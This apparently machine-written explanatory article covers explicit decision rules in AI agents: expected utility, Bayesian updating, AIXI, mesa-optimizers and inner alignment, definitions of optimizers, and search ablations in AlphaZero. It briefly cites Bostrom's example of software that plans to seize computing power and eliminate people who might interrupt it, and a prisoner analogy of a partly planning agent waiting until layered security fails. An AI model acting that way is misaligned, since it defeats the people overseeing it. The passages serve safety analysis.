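# Explicit decision rules as a source of optimisation in AI systems

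## What is an explicit decision rule, and how does an agent run one?

An explicit decision rule is a procedure for forming beliefs or choosing actions that programmers write into an AI agent. An agent here is any system that repeatedly receives observations and responds with actions, such as a chess program or a delivery robot. Most of what current AI systems do comes instead from training, which adjusts a neural network's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) until its outputs score well. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, and often nobody can say exactly what it is. One system can combine both kinds of procedure. For example, a chess program can use a hand-written search through moves and a trained network to judge positions.

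The best-known explicit rule has two steps, both drawn from decision theory, the formal study of choice. The agent revises its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, traces utility back to Bernoulli in 1738, its first axiomatic treatment to von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944, and the version that became standard to Leonard Savage in 1954. AI safety researchers later adopted the rule as a model of how a powerful goal-driven machine might behave, and many of their arguments concern agents that follow it exactly.

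### The two formulas at work

Suppose a robot has to get a parcel over a river. It can cross a bridge or take a long road around. The bridge may be iced, and the programmers have entered a probability of 0.2 for that. They have also scored the outcomes: 10 for crossing a clear bridge, −20 for driving onto an iced one, and 3 for the long road, whatever the state of the bridge. The expected utility of an action a is

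EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

where s runs over the possible states of the world, P(s) is the probability of each, and U(a, s) is the utility of taking action a in that state. Crossing comes to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. The long road comes to 3, so the robot crosses. The margin is thin. If the probability of ice is p, crossing is worth 10 − 30p, and that drops below 3 once p passes about 0.23.

Now give the robot a sensor. It reports ice with probability 0.9 when there is ice and with probability 0.1 when there is none, and this morning it reports ice. Bayes' theorem turns the old probability of a hypothesis H into a new one, given the data D:

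P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) ÷ P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the observation. P(D | H) is the likelihood, the probability of what the robot observed if the hypothesis is true. P(D) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add to one. Likelihood times prior is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for an iced bridge and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for a clear one. These sum to 0.26, so the probability of ice rises from 0.2 to 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.69.

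The probability of ice given a report of ice is 0.69, though people tend to expect something closer to 0.9. Out of a hundred such mornings, the bridge is iced on twenty, and the robot gets eighteen correct reports of ice. It is clear on the other eighty, and the robot gets eight false alarms. Eighteen of the twenty-six reports are therefore true. This probability is still far above the threshold. Crossing is now worth about −10.8, so the robot takes the road.

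The new probability serves as the prior for the next reading. If the sensor's errors are independent of one another, the arithmetic runs like this:

| Sensor reports so far | Probability of ice | Expected utility of crossing | Choice (long road = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 4.0 | Cross |
| Ice | 0.69 | −10.8 | Long road |
| Clear | 0.03 | 9.2 | Cross |
| Ice, then ice | 0.95 | −18.6 | Long road |
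| Ice, then clear | 0.20 | 4.0 | Cross |

The usual justification for maximising expected utility is a theorem of Savage's, which Ortega sets out in full. Savage proved that if a decision maker's preferences among possible acts satisfy seven consistency conditions (one is that someone who prefers f to g and g to h must prefer f to h), then those preferences amount to maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities. The probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities except for their scale and zero point, so doubling all three of the robot's scores would not change its choices. Programmers who build an explicit agent work in the opposite direction, writing down the probabilities and utilities from which the agent computes its choices.

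The theorem guarantees that an agent's choices are consistent, but not that they succeed. The robot's 4 is an average calculated from its own numbers. If the bridge is in fact iced on half of all mornings, crossing without looking at the sensor earns −5 on average, but the robot still calculates 4. Ortega points out that when an agent does not know its environment, little can be said in general about how its calculated expected utility compares with the true one.

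### The loop

Running the rule means repeating four steps:

1. Observe: read the sensor.
2. Update: revise the probability of every hypothesis by Bayes' theorem.
3. Predict: for each available action, work out the probabilities of its outcomes.
4. Choose: compute each action's expected utility and take the highest.

The decision rule takes only a few lines of code. Good agents differ from bad ones almost entirely in what those lines operate on: the hypotheses and their prior, the world model (which predicts what will follow from an action), and the utilities. People supplied all of this by hand for the robot, but in agents that do anything difficult, much of it usually comes from training.

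### Planning several steps ahead

One pass through the loop chooses one action, but an action is often useful only because of what the agent does later. Suppose the sensor is off and switching it on reduces utility by 1. The robot can now cross at once (worth 4), take the road at once (worth 3), or switch on the sensor and then decide.

To value the third option, the robot works backwards. The sensor will report ice with probability 0.26, and the best move will then be to take the road, worth 3. It will report a clear bridge with probability 0.74, and the best move will then be to cross, worth about 9.2. The weighted average is 7.58, and subtracting 1 for using the sensor leaves 6.58, so the robot switches it on.

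This procedure is expectimax. It takes a maximum wherever the agent moves and an average wherever the world does, alternating down a tree of possible futures. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the general recursion, which in simplified notation is

V(h) = maxₐ Σₒ P(o | h, a) × (r + V(h, a, o))

Here h is the history so far, o is the observation that may follow action a, r is the reward that comes with it, and V is the value of continuing optimally from that point. Hutter uses chess to show why the later terms matter. The reward arrives only when the game is won, so an agent that maximised only its next reward would play very badly.

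The robot gathers information because it calculates that the information is worth more than the resources needed to get it. Its program contains no explicit instruction to gather information, and the robot would stop as soon as further readings could no longer be worth the resources they require.

The difficulty is the size of the tree. With only two actions and two possible observations at each step, the number of branches quadruples per step. Ten steps give about a million futures, and twenty give about a trillion.

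### AIXI, the rule without limits

The robot chose between two hypotheses, and people had to supply both of them along with the prior. Hutter's AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, removes that dependence. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating its observations and rewards. The prior, due to Ray Solomonoff, gives each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so every additional bit halves the weight and simpler worlds start out more probable. AIXI then runs expectimax over this mixture. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the whole agent as a single formula, which without its indices reads

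next action = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

"Arg max" means "the action that gives the maximum". The last sum has the same effect as applying Bayes' theorem, because it adds up the weights of only those programs q that reproduce the history so far and the imagined future, which excludes any program that has already made a wrong prediction. The bracket contains the rewards from the present step k to the final step m. The alternating maxima and sums on the left are expectimax.

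*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), explains that AIXI is optimal on average. No other agent earns a higher average reward across all computable environments, weighted by Solomonoff's prior, although other agents can earn more in particular environments.

Much of the appeal comes from a bound on learning speed. If the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers, with prior probability p, then the expected squared errors of its predictions sum to at most ln(1/p) over all time. Ortega gives the proof and credits it to Hutter. If the true hypothesis is that the bridge is iced, and its prior is 0.2, the limit is about 1.6. Under a prior of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the true program in bits, the limit grows by only 0.69 per bit.

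That guarantee covers only what the agent observes along the path it takes, and an agent can predict well there and still choose badly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, but also recounts a result by Leike and Hutter. They constructed a "dogmatic" prior under which the agent is nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary course of behaviour will bring zero reward for ever. The agent therefore never departs from that course, and never collects the evidence that would correct this belief. A robot with no sensor and a prior of 0.9 for ice has a milder version of the same problem, because each morning it takes the long road, arrives as predicted, and learns nothing about the bridge.

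### Why real agents approximate

AIXI cannot run on any computer, because it would have to consult every program, including those that never finish, and no general procedure can identify which ones those are. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI as normally defined is not even limit computable. A quantity is limit computable if an algorithm can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has done so. Part of the difficulty is that when two actions have exactly equal value, either will do, but establishing that they are equal may take for ever. An agent that accepts an action within some small margin ε of the best avoids that problem. With this margin and a change to how the definition treats an infinite future, Leike and Hutter obtained a version that is limit computable.

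A limit-computable agent is still far from practical. Hutter also designed a bounded variant, AIXItl, which competes only with agents whose programs are at most l bits long and use at most t units of computing time. AIXItl's own computing time is of the order of t × 2^l. For programs of 100 bits, the length of about a dozen typed characters, 2^l is already about 10^30.

Expectimax on its own is computable in principle when the rules are known and the game is finite. Leike and Hutter remark that infinite computing power would make chess or go trivial. But Genewein and colleagues observe that, in practice, brute-force search fails in nearly every domain that is not a toy, including chess.

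More computing power also does not solve a separate problem. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot store even one fully accurate hypothesis about it. The learning guarantee above requires the true hypothesis to be on the agent's list, and for a physical robot, strictly speaking, it never is. The guarantee that made exact updating so attractive therefore does not apply to such an agent. The agent may still do well, but expecting this requires a different argument.

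Working agents therefore keep the form of the rule and approximate its inputs. The most common method is tree search, which explores some of the possible sequences of moves and replies and stops well short of the end. A value function, usually learned, then estimates how good the situation at that point is in the long run. A robot with forty junctions ahead of it might plan through the next four and use a trained network to score the places it could reach. An early attempt to approximate AIXI was MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces the space of all programs with a manageable class of models and samples possible futures instead of listing them all. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) ranked it as the most powerful systematic approximation up to then. Genewein and colleagues see a similar approach in present-day AI, where developers train a very large predictor and then add explicit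 planning, but they say it is an open question how closely current agents follow this approach.

An agent can also run an explicit decision rule without a world model. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) contrasts model-based agents, which plan with an explicit model of their environment, with model-free agents, which learn only an estimate of the reward that each action will bring. Model-free agents pick the action with the highest estimate, and practitioners have often preferred them because they avoid the computation that planning requires.

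*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, the first model-free agent with a proof of optimality in Hutter's general setting. AIQI applies Bayesian updating to hypotheses about its own future reward, without simulating the environment. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except for a small share of the time when it explores at random. Given enough time, it comes within any chosen margin of optimal, provided its hypotheses include the correct one. An agent can therefore have explicit rules for updating and choosing without an explicit model of its environment.

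### A network that goes straight to the answer

A trained network can act without an explicit decision rule. If developers show a small network thousands of winter mornings and reward it for good outcomes, it may learn only to link "ice reported" to "long road" and "clear reported" to "cross". Each link is a learned heuristic, a shortcut from situation to action that training has stored in the weights. It contains no probability of ice and no score of −20, and it takes almost no computation to run. On winter mornings with a single sensor reading, nobody could tell this robot from the one using the explicit rule by watching it.

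If the prior probability of ice falls to 0.01 in summer, a report of ice is most likely a false alarm. The updated probability of ice is only about 0.08 and crossing has an expected value of 7.5, so the robot with the explicit rule crosses, while the network still takes the long road. This comparison slightly favours the rule, because somebody had to enter the new prior, and a network trained in both seasons with the date as an input could learn to choose correctly in both. It might do so by storing more shortcuts or by learning to carry out something like the calculation itself.

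*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced terms for that last possibility. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score high on an objective it represents explicitly.

The base optimizer is the training process that selects a model's weights. It is usually a form of gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that improves a score. This score is the base objective, such as the average reward in training.

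A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. Its objective, called the mesa-objective, is whatever training happened to find that scored well, and no programmer specifies it. Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that "mesa" comes from Greek and is used as the opposite of "meta".

Outer alignment is agreement between the base objective and what people want. If developers reward the delivery network for speed alone, it can satisfy that objective perfectly and still deliver broken parcels.

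Inner alignment is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, developers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent whose internal objective is to reach red things scores as well in training as one whose objective is to reach doors, but it can score worse in a maze with a blue door and some other red object.

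The terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" also apply to an agent with an explicit decision rule. Outer alignment concerns whether the programmers wrote down the right utilities, for example, whether −20 was the right utility for an iced bridge. Inner alignment concerns whether the finished system, with its learned value function and world model, actually chooses actions according to those utilities.

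## Does an explicit rule make an agent a distinct kind of optimizer?

The bridge robot with the explicit rule and the network trained on winter mornings make the same choices all winter. But only the robot is an optimizer by the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, because it scores its options against an objective that it represents and the network does not. Several researchers have disputed whether this is the right criterion. Four machines are useful for comparing their proposals: a thermostat, a guided missile that steers by a formula, a chess program with a hand-written search and scoring system, and the bridge robot.

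Some of the disagreement is only about words, but the robot and the network also differ in substance. The robot works out each action from its current goal and beliefs, so a change to either can change what it does the same day.

### What the machine does inside

Hubinger and colleagues classify a system as an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, not by how good its results are. Their example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no algorithm. Its designer did the optimising, by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water. An image classifier is similar, because training searched for weights that give few errors, and the finished network generally does no searching.

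A thermostat compares the temperature with a set point and switches the heating on or off. It represents its target explicitly, but it does not qualify because it never compares alternatives. The missile does not qualify either, because it uses a formula to calculate a steering angle from the target's position. The chess program easily qualifies, since it generates and scores many continuations. The bridge robot barely qualifies, because its search covers only two actions.

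Examining a system's internals is meant to help predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective a system uses internally from its behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from its actions. Everything has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense. A bottle cap perfectly maximises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but this doesn't help predict its behaviour. If a system internally searches for options that score well on some objective, that objective should be a good guide to its behaviour even in situations unlike those in training. This argument assumes that search is enough to produce such coherent behaviour. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call this assumption reasonable but add that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

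Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, argued that the definition of a mesa-optimizer should not require search. People usually weigh three or four options at most before acting, and most of the effort goes into thinking of those options. Humans therefore hardly fit the definition, although they are the standard example of an optimizer produced by another optimizer (evolution). Barnett also describes a small network trained in a game with chests and keys. If heading for the nearest key is a good way to earn reward in training, the network may learn to do that and keep doing it where it no longer makes sense. Safety researchers worry about this kind of failure, and it can occur without search.

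The network in this example does pick the action with the highest output in its last layer. Barnett replies that this is the only selection taking place, and that the heuristic has already done all the substantive computation by then. The same doubt applies to model-free agents. They compare options using scores, but it is unclear whether a table of learned estimates is an "explicitly represented objective". Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), the forum version of the second part of their paper, that there was "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, which makes particular networks hard to classify.

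### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, responded that the word "optimizer" covers two different things. Selection means trying out and scoring many options when only the final output matters. Training a network is usually selection, because it doesn't matter how badly the early versions perform. Control means steering along a single path. A thermostat cannot try several ways of heating a room on a given evening and keep the best result, because each action changes the room and the next one has to start from there.

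All four machines are controllers, but only the chess program and the bridge robot also search. Demski notes that a missile can have a simple world model to track its target and still not search if it acts on formulae, but was unsure whether real missiles work this way. A chess program is a controller in the game because it can't take back a move, but internally it is a selector because it considers many moves before playing one. The bridge robot has the same design on a smaller scale. Demski considers this pattern common and thinks the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

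An agent of this design can succeed as a selector, by finding the option that scores highest in its own model, and still fail as a controller because that option turns out badly in the world. This happens to the robot without a sensor if ice is much more common than its prior of 0.2 implies. The robot correctly picks the option with the higher calculated value, and a better search would not help because the fault is in the model.

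The robot could also compare the routes without a model, using real crossings instead of calculated ones. It could try the bridge and the road on alternate mornings for a month, then keep to whichever turned out better. This method needs no assumption about ice, so a wrong prior cannot affect the robot's choice. But the robot may lose several parcels, and it learns only which route is better for this job. A model takes effort to build, but the robot can then use it for other decisions, such as whether to wait until noon. Problems in which an agent learns by trying real options are known as multi-armed bandits, after a gambler facing several slot machines. Demski classes them as control, because every trial is also a real result.

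Demski considered the distinction unfinished, and suggested that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system. In *Two senses of "optimizer"*, Skalse (2019), who also co-wrote the 2019 paper with Hubinger, drew a sharper distinction, between solving an optimisation problem and optimising one's surroundings. A program that finds the cheapest delivery schedule and prints it solves an optimisation problem but does not optimise its surroundings. A simple reinforcement learner that stores a value for each action in each situation optimises its surroundings but runs no internal optimisation algorithm.

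Skalse worried about arguments that switch from one sense of "optimizer" to the other. Skalse's example is a passage in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which software that searches cleverly for a solution comes up with a plan to acquire more computing power and eliminate people who might interrupt it. Skalse saw no good argument that a solver would become such an agent merely by becoming more powerful. One reader objected that every program runs on a physical computer and so affects the world anyway. That is true, but a computer that solves problems very quickly still differs from one that also tries to stop people from turning it off. Likewise, a program can use the expected utility formula only to print advice. That program steers something once people connect its output to wheels or start following its advice.

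### What happens around the machine

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an "optimizing system" without reference to its internal structure, as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of target states, and continues to do so despite disturbances. A room with a thermostat fits this definition. So does a valley with a ball rolling to the bottom, though it would not count as an optimizer under a definition that required a search.

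On this view, systems differ in how much disturbance they can absorb. A barrier across the slope stops the ball, but a robot in the valley with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over. The chess program is a stronger optimizer than the thermostat because it can win against a great variety of replies, whereas an open window in January may stop the thermostat from keeping the room warm. Search is one way to get that robustness, but the definition allows others.

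*Optimization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong that Eliezer Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, treats optimisation as a viewpoint that makes outcomes easier to predict. Someone playing against the chess program Stockfish cannot predict its next move but can predict that it will win. Assuming that a ball on a rugged mountain is heading for the bottom, however, gives the wrong answer. Following the slope step by step shows which pit the ball will get stuck in.

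The entry also gives a measure of optimisation. If a random attempt would do at least as well with probability p, the result contains log₂(1/p) bits of optimisation. By this measure, the bridge robot's choice between two routes contains one bit, because a coin toss would find the better route half the time. If the robot used the same few lines of code to find the single best route among a million, its choice would contain about 20 bits. We can therefore infer very little about how strong an optimizer an agent is from the presence of an explicit rule.

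### When the optimising happened

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) distinguishes direct optimisation, in which an agent computes a good response on the spot, from amortised optimisation, in which it applies a mapping it learned earlier. The bridge robot, the chess program and, in the limit, AIXI are direct optimisers. The trained network is an amortised optimiser, so after a large computation during training, each later decision takes little compute.

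More computing power would affect direct and amortised optimizers differently. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best action according to its model, while an amortised one would come closer to the pattern of solutions in its training data, which may not include the best action. Millidge concludes that a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from anything it has done before, while an amortised one will probably stay closer to its past behaviour and fail mainly by generalising wrongly. This argument is based on how the methods work rather than on measurements, and it would apply cleanly only to systems that use one method alone. Millidge expected advanced AI to combine the two, as Google DeepMind's go program AlphaGo had already done. It used trained networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and a tree search to choose which move to play.

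Douglas (2026), in *Optimisation*, makes a similar distinction but groups the machines differently. Behaviour can achieve an outcome because predictions guided it, or because some process selected it for achieving that outcome. Douglas calls a system predictive if either the system or its designer made the predictions. The thermostat's engineers predicted how a switch would affect a room, so the thermostat belongs with the chess program, and the trained network is in a separate group. Douglas expects selected behaviour to generalise poorly outside familiar conditions, and warns that most real cases are mixtures of the two. One reader doubted that gradient descent counts as selection, since it has no pool of competing candidates.

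| | Thermostat | Missile with a formula | Chess program | Bridge robot | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it search for high-scoring options? | No | No | Yes | Yes, among two | No |
| Selection or control? | Control | Control | Control with selection inside | Control with selection inside | Control |
| Does it bring about a target despite disturbances? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in familiar conditions |
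| Predictive or selective? | Predictive, through its designers | Predictive | Predictive | Predictive | Selective |
| Did people write its decision rule? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

As the last row shows, people wrote the thermostat's rule just as they wrote the robot's, so an explicit rule does not by itself make a machine an optimizer in the structural sense. The rule must also compare options, as expected utility maximisation normally does.

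### Expected utility as a standard and as a procedure

Saying that an agent maximises expected utility can mean that it calculates the expected utility of each option and picks the highest, or only that it chooses as if it did. Savage's theorem supports only the second claim, because its consistency conditions apply to the agent's choices, not the process that produced them.

Describing an agent as maximising expected utility may reveal little about it, as the trained network shows. The network's winter choices match those of the explicit rule with a prior of 0.2 for ice, but they match equally well with any other prior between about 0.03 and 0.73. In summer, the network keeps taking the road after every report of ice. An observer can still describe it as maximising expected utility, now with a badly mistaken belief about the season, although it stores no such belief. Savage's probabilities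 are unique only given the agent's preferences among all possible acts, and an observer sees only a few of those preferences.

Expected utility therefore cannot distinguish the robot from the network when it is used to describe them, but it can still serve as a standard for judging both. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) uses it this way. In that framework, the utility function lies outside the agent and defines the designer's problem. Some agents contain a copy of the function, but an agent does not need one.

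Russell and Subramanian start from the fact that calculating expected utilities takes time. A chess program that searches every line to the end would choose the right move, but might take 10^50 times too long and lose on the clock. They therefore compare programs instead of actions. A program is bounded optimal if it satisfies

l* = arg max V(l, M, E)

where the maximum runs over every program l that the machine M can run, and V is the average utility that the program earns in the environments E, including the effects of any delay. The designer has to solve this maximisation problem, or get a training process to solve it approximately. The winning program need not maximise anything when it runs.

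They prove this for simple cases. Suppose a designer has several decision procedures, each with a running time t and a quality q, meaning the expected utility of the action it recommends. If there is a known deadline, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If instead utility falls by c every second, the best program runs the procedure with the highest q − ct. The proofs use only t and q, so they apply whether a procedure calculates expected utilities or uses a shortcut.

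When the sensor reading is free, the two delivery robots make the same choices, and each earns 7.58 on an average winter morning. The robot running the network decides faster than the one running the explicit rule, so the network is the better program if delay has any downside.

Now suppose that half of all mornings are summer mornings, and that the explicit robot has the correct prior for each season. In summer it always crosses and averages 9.70, while the network averages 9.21 because it avoids the bridge after false alarms. Over the whole year the explicit rule gains about 0.24 per morning over the network. It is the better program if the penalty for its extra computing time is less than that.

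A table with four entries, one for each combination of season and sensor report, would beat both of them. It makes the same choices as the rule with almost no computation. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* gives a similar example in tic-tac-toe, which simple rules can play perfectly, so training need not produce a search algorithm. Stored answers become impractical when there are too many situations to store. In chess, for example, most games soon reach a position that nobody has played before, so it is better to calculate moves during play.

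Some problems have a huge number of possible actions and still need no search, because a formula gives the exact answer. Suppose a room is d degrees too cold, and each unit of heating warms it by one degree. The penalty is the square of the gap that remains plus the square of the heating used. For an amount of heating a, that comes to

(d − a)² + a²

Setting the derivative to zero gives a = d/2. Unpredictable draughts that average to zero add a constant to the expected penalty, so they do not change the best choice of a. A controller that always supplies half the gap is therefore optimal among infinitely many possible amounts, and it performs only one multiplication. It maximises expected utility, but it is not an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Engineers call the many-step version of this problem the linear-quadratic regulator.

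### Bayesian updating and natural selection

The other half of the standard rule, Bayesian updating, picks no action. It does have a close mathematical relative in biology. With its denominator written out, Bayes' theorem is

new P(H) = P(H) × P(D | H) ÷ Σ P(H′) × P(D | H′)

The replicator equation, a basic model of natural selection, gives the share x of the population that type i will have in the next generation:

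new xᵢ = xᵢ × fᵢ ÷ Σ xⱼ × fⱼ

Here f is fitness, the average number of offspring that each member of a type leaves. The two equations are the same if probability replaces population share and likelihood replaces fitness. The robot's update after a report of ice matches one generation of selection in a population of 20 "ice" organisms with a fitness of 0.9 and 80 "clear" ones with a fitness of 0.1. The next generation has 18 "ice" organisms and 8 "clear" ones, so "ice" makes up 69% of it.

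Updating moves probability towards hypotheses that predicted well, and small advantages compound. If one hypothesis gives each of ten observations twice the probability that its rival does, it gains on the rival by a factor of 1,024. Nothing about a hypothesis except its predictions affects the update, so one that predicts well for a bad reason gains just as much. The argument about hostile hypotheses starts from this fact.

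The comparison between updating and natural selection has limits. Updating has no equivalent of mutation, so a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays there, and no new hypotheses appear. The likelihood of a hypothesis also does not depend on its current probability, whereas an animal's fitness often depends on how common its type is. The shared equation does not mean that hypotheses are trying to win, any more than genes are. A program that only reports the probability of ice each morning performs something like selection among beliefs, but it has no preference about whether anybody crosses the bridge. Adding exact updating to an agent improves its information if its list of hypotheses includes a reasonably good one, but it does not give the agent a goal.

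### Changing the goal

In practice, we can find out what an explicit rule contributes by editing the goal and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. Suppose mechanics fit the robot with snow chains. Driving onto an iced bridge is now slow but not disastrous, so the programmers change the utility of that outcome from −20 to 2. The next morning the sensor reports ice. Crossing is worth 0.69 × 2 + 0.31 × 10, or about 4.5, and the road is still worth 3, so the rule selects the bridge.

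The explicit robot crosses at once, although it has never before crossed after a single report of ice. The trained network still takes the road. The old −20 affected its training and is reflected in its answers, but it isn't stored as a number anyone can edit, so the network needs new training before it will behave differently.

Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny physical change can give it a different target and leave it otherwise working. A robot moving a vase stores the destination in a few memory registers, so changing those registers is enough to retarget it. No comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different part of its valley. A tree is somewhere in between, since giving it leaves of another shape would mean editing the genes in all its cells at once.

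A machine can be retargetable without searching. Turning a thermostat's dial, for example, gives it a new target. If somebody raises the target temperature, the heating formula makes the controller supply half of the new gap, which is correct. But if heating becomes more expensive, so that the penalty is (d − a)² + 3a², the best response drops to a quarter of the gap. The controller still supplies half, because the old price is part of its formula.

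Agents that combine explicit and learned parts are harder to judge. If the programmers of the hand-written chess program reverse the sign of its scores, it will play to lose as skilfully as it played to win. If a trained value function judges its positions instead, reversing only the score for the final result doesn't change those judgements, so the program keeps playing to win until its search can reach the end of the game. A robot that plans four junctions ahead and uses a network for the rest of the journey has the same problem with its −20. People have to measure how much of a real system's behaviour would change with the edit.

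Passing the test also does not prove that people wrote the rule. A network trained with many different utilities as inputs might learn to respond to a new one, at least within the range covered in training.

For any single number in the goal, the difference is one of kind, because the agent either calculates its action from the current value or uses stored responses that were based on the old one. For a whole agent, the difference is more a matter of degree, because agents vary in how many of these numbers they can respond to changes in, and how far. The thermostat follows changes to one number, while the bridge robot follows changes to all of its utilities and its prior. Even so, no change to those numbers will make the robot consider a third route that is missing from its list. The reply in the forum exchange *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*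 (2026) was that a precise boundary is still an open research question, and that systems are more like optimizers the more reliably they reach a target from any starting point and past any obstacle.

Even so, a small amount of planning can matter a great deal for safety. In the discussion of Barnett's post, one commenter imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol has no plans to escape, though she would walk out if she found a door open. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on his escape for one. The prison's architect has to treat Bob like Alice, even though he is more like Carol in character. Five layers of security that are each 90% reliable will hold Carol with 99.999% certainty if they fail independently. Bob, like Alice, will work towards a moment when all five fail together, though he will take longer to find it. The commenter's test was whether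 explicit optimisation for a wrong goal explains any substantial part of a system's behaviour. An agent that runs mostly on learned heuristics but has a short planning step could pose the same problem as Bob.

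## How can the work of the rule be told apart from that of learned heuristics?

Most capable agents with an explicit rule also contain trained networks, and researchers cannot tell which part was responsible for an agent's actions just by watching them. They therefore run ablations, in which they remove, weaken or replace a component and measure how much performance changes. Games suit this work because the results are easy to score and the search is a separate piece of code that researchers can switch off.

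The main subjects of study have been two DeepMind programs, AlphaZero and MuZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which was given only the rules of chess, shogi and go and learned them by playing against itself. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero, which matched AlphaZero without being given the rules and also learned 57 Atari video games.

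### How the search picks a move

AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value, which is an estimate of the game's expected result, with a win counting as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. This value is already an expected utility, but it comes from training.

A tree search then improves on these estimates by running many simulations, each of which adds one position to a tree of possible continuations. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Each has four steps:

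1. Selection: start from the current position and follow moves already in the tree, taking the move with the highest score each time, until reaching a move that the search has not yet tried.
2. Expansion: add the position that follows this move to the tree.
3. Evaluation: run the network on the new position to get its value and move probabilities.
4. Backing up: go back along the path and include the new value in the average of every move on it.

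The score used in selection is

score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) × √ΣN ÷ (1 + N(a)) × C

Q(a) is the average value from earlier simulations that went through move a, P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of visits to it, and ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves in that position. C starts at 1.25 and is still below 1.3 after 800 visits. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried.

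Suppose a position has three moves and 16 visits so far, so √ΣN is 4. Values run from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win).

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 11 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The next simulation goes to B, although A has the higher average. Suppose it ends in a position worth 0.30. B's average becomes (4 × 0.55 + 0.30) ÷ 5 = 0.50 and its score falls to about 0.76, so the following simulation goes to A. When the simulations run out, the program plays the most visited move, or picks a move at random in proportion to the visits. This approximates the rule of taking the highest expected utility, because moves with high averages tend to get more visits. With enough simulations and a correct model, the search converges on optimal play.

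The same formula gives different choices when the learned numbers change. If the network had given A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.1, with the rest of the table unchanged, A would have scored 0.89 and B 0.65.

| Part of the search | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Selection formula, constants, counting and averaging | Hand-written | Hand-written |
| Move probabilities (P) | Learned | Learned |
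| Values of new positions, which Q averages | Learned | Learned |
| The position that follows a move | Rules of the game | Learned |
| Which moves are legal | Rules of the game | Rules for the current position, learned deeper in the tree |
| Result of a finished game inside the tree | Rules of the game | Learned |

AlphaZero both plans and learns. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two partly by what each stores. Planning keeps a solution for situations near the current one and then discards it, while learning keeps one for all situations.

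### Removing the search

The simplest ablation is to switch off the search and let the network play alone. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did this with AlphaZero and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same design. Every pair of programs in their tournament played 400 games. On the Elo scale they used, a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 means about 91%.

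| | Move probabilities alone | Values alone | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

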